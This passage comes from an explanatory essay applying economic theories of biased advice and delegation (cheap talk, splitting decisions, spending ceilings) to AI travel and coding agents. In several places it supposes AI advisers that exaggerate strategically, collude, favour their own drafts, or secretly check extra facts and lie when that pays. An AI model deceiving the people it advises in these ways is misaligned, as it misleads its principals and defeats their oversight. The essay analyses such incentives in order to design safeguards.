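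Usually both agents will be biased about both purchases. The two correct prices can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the ticket price on the horizontal axis and the hotel price on the vertical axis. Each agent's bias is an arrow from that point to the outcome the agent would like. Suppose an agent's report can move the outcome only along the line through the correct point perpendicular to that agent's arrow. The correct point is then the closest the agent can get to the outcome it would like, so it can do no better than tell the truth, however large its bias.

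The traveller uses each agent's answer to limit the outcomes the other agent can bring about to a line. Suppose the first agent wants the traveller to spend $300 too much on the ticket and $100 too much on the hotel, and the second wants $100 too much on the ticket and $300 too much on the hotel. The traveller asks the first for the ticket price plus three times the hotel price, and the second for three times the ticket price plus the hotel price. If the right prices are $500 for the ticket and $800 for the hotel, the honest answers are 2,900 and 2,300, and the traveller can solve for both prices. If the first agent answers 2,980 while the second answers honestly, the traveller will work out $490 and $830. Those prices are slightly further than the right ones from the $800 and $900 the first agent wanted.

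The method fails if the arrows are parallel. Two agents that both want $300 extra on the ticket and $100 extra on the hotel have the same line, so both are honest about the same combination of prices and neither can be trusted about the other. The method also fails if their biases are exactly opposite. In theory the slightest difference in direction is enough, and Battaglini shows that, with quadratic losses, the advisers can't agree on a pair of lies that both would stick to. But in practice a slight difference gives very poor answers. If the agents make independent random errors, the typical error in the traveller's solution grows in proportion to 1/sin φ, where φ is the angle between the arrows. At 5 degrees, a typical error of $20 becomes about $230.

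Errors also cause the difficulty that Levy and Razin raised in 2007. The traveller has to ignore what the first agent reveals about the second agent's question. That is easy when the second agent has already answered it perfectly. As Habermacher explains their argument, when both advisers have only noisy information and the decisions depend on each other, the principal can no longer commit to ignoring anything useful. Each adviser then expects its report to affect decisions on which it is biased, and communication can break down. (Giving one of the decisions away is another way to stop using advice on it, which the next section takes up.)

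Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, object that Battaglini's model sets no limits on the range of possibilities. They imagine a government dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare, with one adviser who favours education and another who favours the military. Under Battaglini's method, if one adviser lies, the two reports can together call for more than the whole budget. The government must then respond in a way that does not reward either adviser for causing the contradiction.

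Whether full honesty is possible depends on the shape of the range of options and the direction of the agents' biases. The traveller can spend between $200 and $1,200 on each of two purchases, so the range is a square. If both agents lean towards spending more on both purchases, full honesty is possible at any level of bias, because the traveller can respond to contradictory reports by spending $200 on each, which both agents strongly disfavour. If one agent's bias is over $500 on both purchases and the other leans the opposite way on at least one, full honesty is impossible.

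So Battaglini's method fails when the advisers' biases are parallel, but honesty is still possible. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when both biases point the same way, the principal can always get the truth by believing whichever report is less favourable to the advisers, much like the rule of taking the lower price. This brings back the danger of collusion, which may be serious for AI agents that can exchange messages or come from the same developer.

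### Whether two AI systems are two advisers

Two AI systems can fail to be independent because they make the same errors or because they have the same interests. For example, both might misread an airline's refund rules, or training might have rewarded both for smooth trips and neither for saving money. Shared errors and shared interests have quite different effects, and the theory of honest advice is about shared interests.

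Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion even when both systems are honest. If each system's error has variance σ² and the correlation between the errors is ρ, averaging their answers leaves a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0 the second system halves the variance, but at ρ = 0.8 it removes only a tenth. Battaglini's method, however, magnifies only errors that differ between the agents, so shared errors are comparatively harmless. If both agents are wrong about the prices by the same $20, the traveller's solution is wrong by $20 whatever the angle between their biases.

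Even the leading models still fall short often enough for shared errors to matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, which graded their work against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met it, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

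But two models can both fall short without making the same mistakes, and average scores don't show how much their mistakes overlap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in an earlier round of the same project, which included tasks such as graphic design and planning research. If two models each miss 35% of what the graders look for, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same thing about 12% of the time. If their misses overlap completely, both will miss the same thing 35% of the time. Someone would have to compare the two models' failures item by item to find out how much they overlap.

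If a model preferred its own output to better work by others, that would be closer to a bias in the sense of the theory, because it would pull the advice in a predictable direction. An agent that drafted a plan and then advised on whether to adopt it would lean towards adopting it. How much a second model could help depends on the source of the preference. If each model favours only its own drafts, their biases point in different directions, and the principal can ask each one to judge only comparisons that don't include its own work. If models favour machine-written work in general, their biases point in the same direction, and a person whose plan competes with an AI's will be at a disadvantage whichever model judges. A test that only compares a model's own work with human work can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

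A user can also try to make the biases differ by giving the systems different instructions. Suppose two assistants both lean towards spending $300 too much on the ticket and $300 too much on the hotel. The user tells the first to be strict about hotel prices and the second to be strict about ticket prices, then asks the first only about the hotel and the second only about the ticket. If the instructions remove those biases completely, this is Battaglini's easiest case. But if the first assistant still leans towards spending $100 too much on hotels, it will overstate the right hotel price by $100, and a user who thinks the instruction worked will overpay by that amount.

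## Delegating a contested decision to improve advice on another

A traveller who chooses both the ticket and the hotel can't ignore what an agent's report reveals about either, so an agent's strong bias about the ticket can make the agent's advice about the hotel worse. Habermacher shows that the traveller can sometimes get better advice about the hotel by letting someone else choose the ticket.

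### Two facts behind two budgets

In the last section, a trip's importance and the city's busyness each affected both the ticket budget and the hotel budget. Call these facts θ₁ and θ₂. They are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The right budgets are

δ₁ = w₁θ₁ + (1 − w₂)θ₂ for the ticket, and

δ₂ = (1 − w₁)θ₁ + w₂θ₂ for the hotel.

Both weights are between 1/2 and 1. Importance therefore matters more for the ticket than for the hotel, and busyness matters more for the hotel, except that a fact with a weight of 1/2 matters equally for both. If both weights are 1, the decisions are unconnected. The traveller's loss is (y₁ − δ₁)² + (y₂ − δ₂)², and the loss of an agent with biases b₁ and b₂ is (y₁ − δ₁ − b₁)² + (y₂ − δ₂ − b₂)². Only information links the decisions, since the money spent on one doesn't change what is worth spending on the other.

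The traveller can ask several agents. As before, each has one rough indication of each fact, and the chance that the indication is "high" equals the fact's true value. When k agents report a fact honestly, the traveller's remaining uncertainty about it, measured as variance, averages 1/(6(k + 2)).

An agent that exaggerates θ₁ by a small amount raises the ticket budget by w₁ times that amount and the hotel budget by (1 − w₁) times that amount. Its incentive to exaggerate θ₁ therefore depends on a weighted average of its two biases, w₁b₁ + (1 − w₁)b₂. For θ₂, the weighted average is (1 − w₂)b₁ + w₂b₂.

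Suppose both weights are 0.7, and the agents' developers earn commissions from airlines but not from hotels. Each agent leans towards spending $600 too much on the ticket and has no bias on the hotel, so its biases are 0.6 and 0. The blended conflict is 0.42 over importance and 0.18 over busyness. Even if no other agent reports, an agent can be honest about a fact only when the conflict over it is below about 0.097. So the traveller can't believe these agents about either fact, even though they have no bias on the hotel.

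If someone else buys the ticket and the agents' reports reach only the traveller, those reports affect only the choice of hotel. The bias on the hotel is zero, so both conflicts disappear and every agent can honestly report both facts.

### Who should take the ticket

Suppose there are ten of these agents and an eleventh with a ticket bias of only $100 and no hotel bias. The eleventh is honest with the traveller under every arrangement below.

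| Arrangement | Ticket loss | Hotel loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller keeps both decisions | 0.0322 | 0.0322 | 0.0644 |
| Eleventh agent buys the ticket | 0.0422 | 0.0074 | 0.0497 |
| One of the ten buys the ticket | 0.3681 | 0.0074 | 0.3755 |
| Traveller fixes the ticket at $700 before asking | 0.0483 | 0.0074 | 0.0558 |

Letting the eleventh agent buy the ticket makes the ticket slightly worse but the hotel much better, with the typical miss on the hotel falling from $180 to $86. Habermacher calls this an indirect informational gain, because by giving up one decision, the principal gets more useful information for the other.

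A direct informational gain is an improvement in what the decision-maker knows about the delegated decision. Delegating the ticket to the eleventh agent produces no such gain, because the choice is based on that agent's two indications whether the agent or the traveller buys the ticket. Delegating to one of the other ten would produce a large direct gain, since the remaining nine share its bias and would be honest with it. But a $600 bias adds 0.36 to the loss, and even perfect information about the ticket could reduce the loss by at most 0.0483. Direct gains alone therefore can't justify delegating to an agent whose bias is above about $220.

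Fixing the ticket budget in advance works nearly as well here as using the best delegate, because it also stops the reports from influencing the ticket. A traveller with no suitable delegate could do this, but would have to keep to $700 even after learning that a different figure is right.

Habermacher proves a more general result about adding advisers who have a large bias on one decision and none on the other. If enough of them join a group of advisers, whatever its makeup, the principal should delegate the contested decision and keep the other, provided that someone tolerably unbiased is available to make the contested one.

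How unbiased the delegate must be depends on the advice the principal already gets. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all the original advisers would be honest with a principal who kept both decisions, and nobody advises the delegate. With weights of 0.7 and one original adviser, the delegate's bias can be up to about $180. (The published proposition applies the limit to the bias itself, but the proof derives it for the square of the bias.) With four original advisers, the limit falls to zero. The delegate would then choose the ticket with so much less information that even perfect advice on the hotel could only just make up for it. The limit is usually less strict in practice, since some of the original advisers would probably be honest with the delegate too.

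The hotel bias doesn't have to be zero either, but even a small one matters when there are many advisers, because each report then moves the traveller's estimate only slightly. An agent can therefore lie to raise the price by roughly the small amount it wants. If the ten agents each had a hotel bias of $20, only five agents, counting the one that buys the ticket, could be fully honest at the same time. The total loss would be at most 0.0560, so delegating the ticket would still be worthwhile.

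This works only if the traveller really loses control of the ticket. In his thesis, Habermacher calls the benefit a "commitment value of delegation". It serves the same purpose as ignoring part of each report in Battaglini's method. Another assumption of the model is that decision-makers can't pass on what advisers have told them. If the traveller forwarded the hotel advice to whoever was buying the ticket, the agents' reports would affect the ticket again, and they would have the same reason to lie as before.

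### When the biases cancel out

Keeping both decisions can also make advisers more honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) give the example of a firm that talks about its profits to a bond-rating agency and a union. Whatever its profits, the firm wants a high rating and low wage demands, so neither audience can believe what the firm says in private. In public, claiming high profits helps its rating but hurts it in wage talks, so it may have no reason to lie. They call this mutual discipline. In the opposite case, which they call subversion, the firm would be honest with one audience in private, but its public statements can't be believed because the other audience is also listening.

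Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, give numerical examples of both cases in the standard model, with one fact and two listeners. In public, the speaker behaves as if facing a single listener whose bias is the average of the two. With biases of −1/2 and 1/2, the average is zero, so the speaker can tell both listeners everything in public, despite being unable to tell either of them anything in private. With biases of 0 and 1/2, the speaker would be completely honest with the first listener in private, but the average of 1/4 is just enough to make a public message uninformative.

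When a principal keeps two decisions, the adviser's message affects both, as if two audiences heard it together. Delegating one decision separates the audiences. This helps against subversion, where the adviser would advise honestly on one decision if the same message didn't also affect the other. But it destroys mutual discipline, where the adviser is honest only because the message affects both decisions.

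For example, suppose an agent wants the traveller to spend $600 too much on the ticket and $600 too little on the hotel. As in the last section, the agent has no reason to push both budgets in the same direction, so the traveller can believe it when its indications of importance and busyness are both high or both low. When one is high and the other is low, the agent can't credibly say which is which, because it would always claim the combination that favours the ticket. Advice from one such agent lowers the traveller's total loss from 0.0967 to 0.0689. If the traveller delegated the ticket, the agent would have a $600 bias on the only decision it still advised on, and its advice would be worthless.

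An agent that wants to overspend by $600 on both purchases is credible in the opposite situation, when one indication is high and the other low. Its report then effectively ranks the two purchases. Habermacher finds that the principal should keep both decisions if there are enough agents of these two kinds.

People seem to respond to a second audience in roughly this way. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) had 48 Princeton students play games with one sender and either one or two receivers. They compared games with two receivers to the same games with only one of them. The senders' honesty changed as the theory predicts in all ten comparisons, and the receivers' trust did in eight. Receivers focused too much on their own relationship with the sender and partly overlooked the other receiver, although they improved with practice. A traveller could make a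 similar mistake by dismissing everything an agent reports because it is obviously biased about tickets, even when an opposite bias about hotels makes some of its reports credible.

### What advisers choose to learn

As the last section explained, an agent can be more credible when it knows only one of the two facts, but this works only if the traveller knows what the agent has looked at. When advisers can look things up in secret, Habermacher finds that specialisation still helps only if information is hard enough to get. If it is too easy, an adviser who is supposed to know one fact will secretly check the other and lie whenever knowing both makes lying worthwhile. An AI agent can look up another fact with almost no effort, so the traveller would probably have to block its access to the second fact.

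Another remedy is to get the second fact from other advisers. Suppose an agent knows both facts but can be believed only about the trip's importance. If nobody else reports on the city, the agent stays honest only while its blended conflict over importance is below 0.027. If ten others report honestly on the city, the limit rises to 0.081, because the agent's own indication about the city then adds little to what the traveller already knows. Habermacher calls this beneficial congestion.

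Delegation also affects whether advisers bother to learn. Learning takes effort in the model, so an adviser does it only if it expects to reveal the information and improve a decision by doing so. With weights of 0.7 and no other reports, learning either fact is worth 0.0161 to an adviser whose report will inform both decisions. If the report will inform only the hotel decision, learning about busyness is worth 0.0136 and learning about importance only 0.0025. Advisers will then tend to learn how busy the city is and neglect the trip's importance, even though importance still has a weight of 0.3 in the hotel budget.

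Habermacher also considers a principal who has to allocate the decisions before knowing the advisers' biases. If those biases are equally likely to take any value in a range, a principal who splits the decisions between two people should expect each of them to receive less information, and most of it to be about the fact that matters more for their own decision. Splitting the decisions does as well as keeping them together only if each fact matters for just one decision. The abstract of Habermacher's later version, which the *RAND Journal of Economics* accepted in 2025, presents this loss of perspective as a main finding and doesn't mention the benefit of giving away a contested decision. The table above leaves out the loss because its agents get their indications without effort or expense. If getting them took effort or money, the improvement in the hotel decision would be smaller.

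### Giving away what people usually keep

Habermacher's result goes against the common practice of deciding contested matters oneself and delegating the rest. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may be especially reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions, and that delegation can shift accountability.

Part of the conflict is only a difference in terminology. The model calls a decision contested if the adviser is biased on it, so buying a plane ticket can be contested while a painful moral choice may not be. The model also supports the common practice in one respect, since letting one of the ten agents buy the ticket is by far the worst arrangement in the table.

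But some of the conflict is real. A traveller who distrusts the agents about tickets will naturally make that decision herself and keep asking them about hotels. In the model, this ruins their advice about hotels. Fixing the ticket budget beforehand may be the easiest solution to accept, because a human still makes the contested decision and remains accountable for it.

To use the delegated version with AI, the traveller would need a separate system to buy the ticket, with a much smaller bias than the advisers have. A second copy of the same model would probably share their bias. The ticket buyer would also have to share no memory with the advisers and have no access to the hotel advice. This loses the usual advantage of having one assistant plan a whole trip, which is that it can use everything it knows for every booking.

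The advisers would also have to behave differently once they had no influence over the ticket. Habermacher's advisers work out what their reports will affect and adjust them accordingly. A language model rewarded in training for selling expensive trips might keep exaggerating a trip's importance even when this could no longer affect the ticket.

Current evidence suggests that language models don't behave much like the advisers in these theoretical models. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a fact, a bias and a payoff rule, and asked each to advise on a single decision. The theory predicts vague messages, but the language models mostly reported the true figure plus their bias. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, messages from seven of them averaged 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the size of the bias, compared with 0.18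 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. The researchers left the eighth out of the averages because it broke the required format too often. Telling the language models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

A traveller who knows the bias can subtract it from such reports. Delegating the ticket would then be a mistake, because the hotel advice is already as good as it can be. But this may not last. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. So they can be strategically vague, though they usually aren't unless prompted.

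This experiment also set the bias as a number in the prompt. If training had produced the bias, the traveller might not know how much to subtract, and delegating the ticket could be worthwhile again. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving AI advisers two linked decisions and then taking one away.

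## Decisions that reinforce or offset each other

Only information linked the ticket and the hotel, but many decisions affect each other more directly. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to rework part of its software, and must decide how many days to spend redesigning the code and how many to spend testing it. An ambitious redesign breaks more things, which makes tests more valuable, and good tests make an ambitious redesign safer. Redesign and testing are complements, because doing more of one makes it more worthwhile to do more of the other. Testing and a slow, staged release are substitutes, because both catch bugs, and the more bugs testing catches, the fewer are left for the staged release to catch.

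When decisions are linked in these ways, a principal can't settle each one separately. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study production in which the qualities of many tasks multiply, so poor work on one lowers the value of the rest. Automating one task gives workers more time for the others, which changes the return to automating those. A firm may therefore have to automate several tasks together or none. The machines in this model have no bias and give no advice, whereas Alonso (2009) studies a biased agent that controls one activity and advises on the other.

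### The model

Let y₁ be the days spent on testing and y₂ the days spent on redesign. The state θ is how demanding the job is, measured as the days that each activity would deserve if the company put nothing into the other. The company considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely, while the agent has read the code and knows θ. Leaving out constants, the company's payoff is

−(y₁ − θ)² − (y₂ − θ)² + 2βy₁y₂

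and the agent's is

−(y₁ − (1 + a)θ)² − (y₂ − (1 + a)θ)² + 2βy₁y₂.

The interaction strength β is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero for unconnected activities. The adaptation bias a is a proportion, so an agent with a = 0.25 acts as if every job were 25% more demanding than it is. This bias grows with the state θ and is zero at θ = 0, unlike the constant $100 on the ticket.

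If the company knew θ, it would spend θ/(1 − β) days on each activity. With β = 0.5, it would spend 8 days on testing and 8 on redesign for a job with θ = 4, because each activity makes more of the other worthwhile. The agent with a = 0.25 would spend 10 days on each.

The company can keep both decisions and ask for advice, delegate both, or split them by keeping testing and delegating redesign. Under the split, the agent sends its message and then both sides choose at the same time, so the company sets the testing budget without having seen the redesign. If the agent acted first, its choice would also reveal something about θ, which is a different problem. The company can commit only to who decides what, not to how it will respond to the advice.

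Alonso notes that the model also describes a case in which the agent makes both choices first. The company may be able to reverse both, one or neither, and it sees only the choices it can reverse. The agent then picks figures that it knows the company will let stand.

### How control over one activity affects advice on the other

If the company keeps both decisions and believes that θ is 4, it spends 8 days on each activity. The agent wants 10 days on each, so it would like the company to believe that θ is 5. It therefore wants to exaggerate θ by 25%, which equals a.

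Under the split, the company expects the agent to redesign too much. A bigger redesign needs more testing, so the company raises its own testing budget in response. If it believes that θ is 4, it sets 8⅔ days of testing and expects 9⅓ days of redesign. The agent still wants 10 days of testing, but to get them it only has to convince the company that θ is about 4.6, an exaggeration of 15%. In general, the urge falls from a to

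a/(1 + β(1 + a)).

With a weaker urge to exaggerate, the agent can credibly send more precise messages. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, it in effect reports an interval. The intervals get longer as θ rises, because the bias does too, and they shrink towards nothing near zero, where the two sides agree. In the most informative equilibrium there are infinitely many of them. When the company keeps both decisions, the top interval runs from 3.8 to 10 and the next from 1.5 to 3.8. Under the split, these become 4.7 to 10 and 2.2 to 4.7. If σ² is the variance of θ and b is the urge to exaggerate, the variance that remains after the message averages

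V = 4bσ²/(4b + 3).

This is 25% of the original variance when the company keeps both decisions and 17% under the split.

With substitutes, delegating one activity has the opposite effect. Let y₂ now be the days spent on a staged release, and let β be −0.3. A job with θ = 4 should get about 3.1 days of each activity, but the agent wants about 3.8. If the agent controls the release, the company expects it to be too long and cuts testing to 2.7 days to compensate. To get 3.8 days of testing, the agent must now convince the company that θ is 5.6. Its incentive to exaggerate rises from 25% to 40%, and 35% of the variance remains.

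Giving an agent control of one decision can make it less honest, because it can set that decision however it likes, whatever it has told the company. In the release example, its message then only has to move the testing budget. Alonso shows that the agent would usually become more honest, even with substitutes, if the company kept both decisions but could promise to set one of them as the agent would. The urge to exaggerate would then fall to about 9% in the example, because exaggerating further would push the release past the length the agent itself wants.

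### What each arrangement loses

Alonso measures each arrangement by how far the principal's expected payoff falls short of what it would be if the principal knew the state and made both decisions:

- Retain both: 2V/(1 − β), with b = a in the formula for V.
- Delegate both: 8a²σ²/(1 − β).
- Split: 4a²σ²/(1 − β²) + [2/(1 − β) − a²/(1 − β²) + a² − 1]V, with b = a/(1 + β(1 + a)).

Under the split, both bias and missing information cause losses. The first term of the loss is what the agent's bias would cause if the advice were perfect, and the second is the net loss from imperfect advice.

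The table gives the losses for a = 0.25 in units of σ². One unit is the loss when one activity is off by one standard deviation of θ (about 2.9 days) and the other is exactly right. The last row shows what the loss under the split would be if the advice stayed the same.

| Arrangement | Complements (β = 0.5) | Substitutes (β = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Retain both | 1.00 | 0.385 |
| Delegate both | 1.00 | 0.385 |
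| Split | 0.84 | 0.460 |
| Split, with advice no better or worse than when retaining both | 1.08 | 0.408 |

When decisions are complements, the split is the best arrangement because it improves the advice. Without that improvement, it would be the worst. Alonso describes the principal as willing "to trade control for information". When decisions are substitutes, the split would be slightly worse than the alternatives even if the advice stayed the same, and it does worse still because the advice becomes more exaggerated.

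The example favours the split because 0.25 is the bias at which retaining both decisions and delegating both do equally well, whatever β is. At any other bias, one of them does better than the other and is harder for the split to beat.

Taking back just one activity also helps more when the activities are complements. If the company knew θ exactly, taking testing back from an agent that controlled both activities would cut the loss from 1.00 to 0.33. A smaller testing budget also makes the agent want a smaller redesign, so controlling one activity limits both. For substitutes, the same step would only cut the loss from 0.385 to 0.275, because the agent responds to less testing with an even longer release. If β were below −1/2, taking back one activity would increase the loss even if the company knew θ exactly, but Alonso rules this case out by assumption.

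### When splitting is best

In Alonso's model, the split is the best arrangement only when the activities are complements, the conflict of interest is moderate, and the agent leans towards doing too much.

The lower limit on the bias is (1 + β)/(4 + 7β). The upper limit is the positive solution of (16 − 4β)a² + (8 + β)a = 3(1 + β). Both are 0.25 when β is zero, and they move apart as the complementarity gets stronger.

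| Interaction strength (β) | Biases for which splitting is best |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 to 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 to 0.39 |

Below the range of bias in which splitting the activities is best, the principal should delegate both, and above it the principal should keep both. With β = 0.5 and a bias of only 0.1, the principal loses 0.16 by delegating both, 0.29 by splitting them and 0.47 by keeping both. At a bias of 0.5 the order reverses, and the losses are 4.00 for delegating both, 2.14 for splitting them and 1.60 for keeping both. For substitutes, splitting is never best, and the principal should switch straight from delegating both to keeping both at a bias of 0.25.

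When a is negative, the agent leans towards doing too little, and its advice is much less useful. Its intervals must get shorter as θ rises, so the longest is the one closest to zero and only a limited number can fit. A report with two intervals would need a cutoff at 10/(2 + 4b), which is inside the range only if b is above −1/4.

Suppose a is −0.25 and β is 0.5. If the company keeps both decisions, the advice is worthless and the loss is 4.00. Splitting them makes the agent honest enough to halve the company's uncertainty, and the loss falls to 1.81. Delegating both reduces the loss further, to 1.00. With an agent like this, delegating both is best until the agent leans 50% too low, and from that point on the company should keep both. When the activities are complements, splitting still improves a moderately biased agent's advice, but never enough to make splitting the best choice.

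Splitting the decisions is never strictly best if the quality of the advice is fixed, for example because the agent's knowledge is hard to put into words. In the example with complements, splitting beats retaining both decisions only if more than 33% of the variance remains after the advice, and beats delegating both only if less than 22% remains. Alonso proves that the two requirements conflict for every β. When the advice is poor enough that the principal prefers delegating one activity to retaining both, the principal does at least as well by delegating the other too.

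### Which results depend on the assumptions

The agent has the same bias on both activities in this model, and both respond to the state in the same way, so it makes no difference which one the principal delegates. Alonso points out that the choice would matter if the agent's bias were larger on one activity, and that splitting could then be best even when the quality of advice is fixed. In the earlier example of the ticket and the laptop, where the decisions were unconnected, splitting was best because the biases differed.

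The rule against splitting substitutes also depends on symmetry. Suppose the agent would like 50% too much testing but has no bias about the staged release, so its average bias is still 25%. With β = −0.3, the company still loses 0.385 if it retains both activities, but it now loses 1.10 if it delegates both and 0.26 if it delegates only the release. Delegating only the release makes the agent's advice on testing less honest, leaving 49% of the variance instead of 25%, but the split is still worthwhile because the agent sets the release with full information and no bias. If the company delegated only the testing, the agent would be completely honest about the release, as in the last section, but the loss would again be 1.10 because the agent would do far too much testing.

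Alonso expects the improvement in advice to be more robust. When activities are complements but the biases differ, there should still be one activity the principal can delegate to get more honest advice on the other, although it may not be the one the principal would like to give up.

The best arrangement doesn't depend on how uncertain the principal is, because all three losses are proportional to σ². This also follows from the special assumption that the two sides agree completely when θ is zero. If the agent's bias included a constant part, like the $100 on the ticket, the amount of uncertainty would matter again.

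The result for substitutes depends on what each side cares about, too. Venkatesh (2019), in *Communication and Commitment with Constraints in International Alliances*, models two allies who contribute to a joint effort at the same time, though only one of them knows how much is needed. Their contributions are substitutes, but each ally cares only about a weighted total in which its own contribution counts for more. If the uninformed ally contributes x₁ and the informed one x₂, their losses are

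((x₁ + ηx₂)/(1 + η) − θ)² and ((x₂ + ηx₁)/(1 + η) − θ − b)²,

where η, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the other ally's contribution.

In this model, the informed ally can be completely honest despite its bias. It gains nothing by lying, because it can adjust its own contribution until the total is what it wants, whatever the other ally contributes. In Alonso's model, by contrast, the agent cares about the length of testing for its own sake, and no release decision can make up for a testing budget it thinks is too small.

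The informed ally in the alliance is honest only if it can contribute enough itself. In Venkatesh's example, η is 0.5, b is 0.4, and θ is between 0 and 1. The informed ally wants to contribute θ + 0.8, so it is honest about every state if it can contribute up to 1.8. If the limit is 1, it is honest only when θ is at most 0.2, and above that it has a reason to exaggerate so that the other ally contributes more. If the limit is below 0.8, nothing it says is credible. Capping an agent's own spending had little downside for a single ticket, but here it can make the agent's advice unreliable on a decision that the principal keeps.

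Closely connected decisions don't always need to be made by the same decision-maker. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) studies a firm whose division managers each know only their own division's conditions. When coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. Leaving the decisions to the divisions can therefore work better even when coordination matters a great deal.

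### Applying the model to coding agents

The software examples are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured β or a for a coding agent. To use the model, a company would need to know whether the activities are complements and which way the agent leans, and it can't learn either from existing data.

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, were larger when they contained tests. This is consistent with code changes and tests being complements but doesn't establish it, because in Alonso's model a more demanding job calls for more of both activities even when β is zero or negative. To estimate β, the company would have to change one activity while keeping the difficulty of the job the same, and see whether the other became more worthwhile.

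The direction of the bias is just as unclear. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, reports that agents changed tests in only about half of the pull requests where test changes could have been expected. When agents did add tests alongside code, coverage improved in 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. An earlier comparison, described in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), found that agent-supported and human pull requests included tests at similar rates, but test code made up a larger share of the changes in the agent-supported ones. Agents might therefore be doing too little testing, or too much testing that adds little. The company should consider a split only if the agent tends to test too much.

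Misjudging how two decisions interact does more harm when they are complements. *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (2002) reaches this conclusion for firms in general and recommends that they spend more on learning how complementary activities interact. The same pattern appears in the examples with a bias of 0.25, where a company that splits testing and release because it wrongly thinks they are complements loses an extra 0.075, while one that fails to split redesign and testing loses an extra 0.16.

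It is also doubtful that an AI agent would change its advice in the way the model requires. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly just added a known bias to the true figure. If a coding agent did the same, retaining both decisions would lose nothing, splitting redesign and testing would lose 0.33, and delegating both would lose 1.00.

An agent's advice may also be imprecise for reasons unrelated to its interests, such as misreading the code. If the agent makes the same errors whoever controls the redesign, the quality of its advice is fixed, and splitting the decisions is again never best while the biases are equal. The split helps only if the agent exaggerates strategically and does so less when it expects the company to respond more strongly. A company could test this by asking the agent how demanding past jobs were, using jobs whose difficulty the company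 already knows. It would tell the agent in half the cases that the agent will control the redesign, and in the other half that it will not.

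## Limits that tie delegated decisions together

When a principal splits decisions with an agent, the agent is completely free on the ones it controls. The principal can also delegate several decisions under a shared limit. For example, a firm may give a supervisor a fixed bonus pool to divide among employees, so that being too generous to one leaves less for the others.

### A fixed total

Suppose the traveller lets the agent buy the laptop and phone from the earlier ranking example, where the agent leans towards spending $300 too much on each. The right prices are independent and average $700, so the traveller tells the agent to spend exactly $1,400 in total.

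Suppose the right prices are $500 for a laptop and $800 for a phone. Without a spending limit, the agent would spend $800 and $1,100. To bring the total down to $1,400, it has to cut $500. Its losses are quadratic, so it minimizes its total loss by cutting $250 from each purchase, and it buys a $550 laptop and an $850 phone. Both are $50 too expensive, but the difference between their prices is right, and an unbiased agent spending the same total would have bought the same two things.

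In general, the agent's loss on n purchases is

Σ(yᵢ − θᵢ − b)² = Σ(yᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2bΣ(yᵢ − θᵢ) + nb².

The first term on the right is the traveller's own loss. When the total is fixed, the agent can't change the other two terms, so it minimises the traveller's loss however large b is.

Every purchase then differs from its right price by the same amount, 1/2 − θ̄, where θ̄ is the average of the right prices. The loss per purchase is the variance of that average, σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single right price. On the uniform scale this is 1/(12n), as Frankel (2011) shows in *Aligned Delegation*, or 0.0417 for two purchases and 0.0083 for ten, compared with 0.09 under free delegation. The formula assumes that the agent may occasionally spend less than $200 or more than $1,200.

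The traveller does have to choose the total well. Misjudging the average right price by $100 adds 0.01 to the loss per purchase, which more than doubles that loss when there are ten purchases.

### A ceiling on the total

Most spending limits are ceilings, so the agent may spend less. If the traveller knows that the agent tends to overspend, "at most $1,400" is never worse for the traveller than "exactly $1,400". The agent spends less than $1,400 only when the right prices are so low that even its overspending stays under the ceiling. Its choices are then closer to the right prices than if it had to spend the full amount.

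Since every purchase still misses by the same amount, a ceiling on the total works like a cap on a single decision whose state is θ̄. The best ceiling is looser than the fixed total. For two purchases, it is about $1,493 with the $300 bias and $2,000 with a $100 bias. The table compares the losses per purchase under the best ceiling in each case.

| Arrangement | Bias $100, 2 purchases | Bias $100, 10 purchases | Bias $300, 2 purchases | Bias $300, 10 purchases |
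|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free delegation | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Separate cap on each | 0.0087 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 | 0.0540 |
| Fixed total | 0.0417 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 | 0.0083 |
| Ceiling on the total | 0.0091 | 0.0058 | 0.0366 | 0.0083 |

With two purchases and a small bias, separate caps do slightly better than a ceiling on the total. This is because a cap is useful mainly when the right price is near the top of its range, and two independent prices are rarely both near the top.

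*Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that a ceiling on a weighted average of the decisions can be exactly optimal when the agent's biases are constant, and that more general caps come close to the ideal outcome when there are many independent decisions. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) describes the leading case, in which losses are quadratic and the states are independent and normally distributed, so the uniform prices in the table fall outside it.

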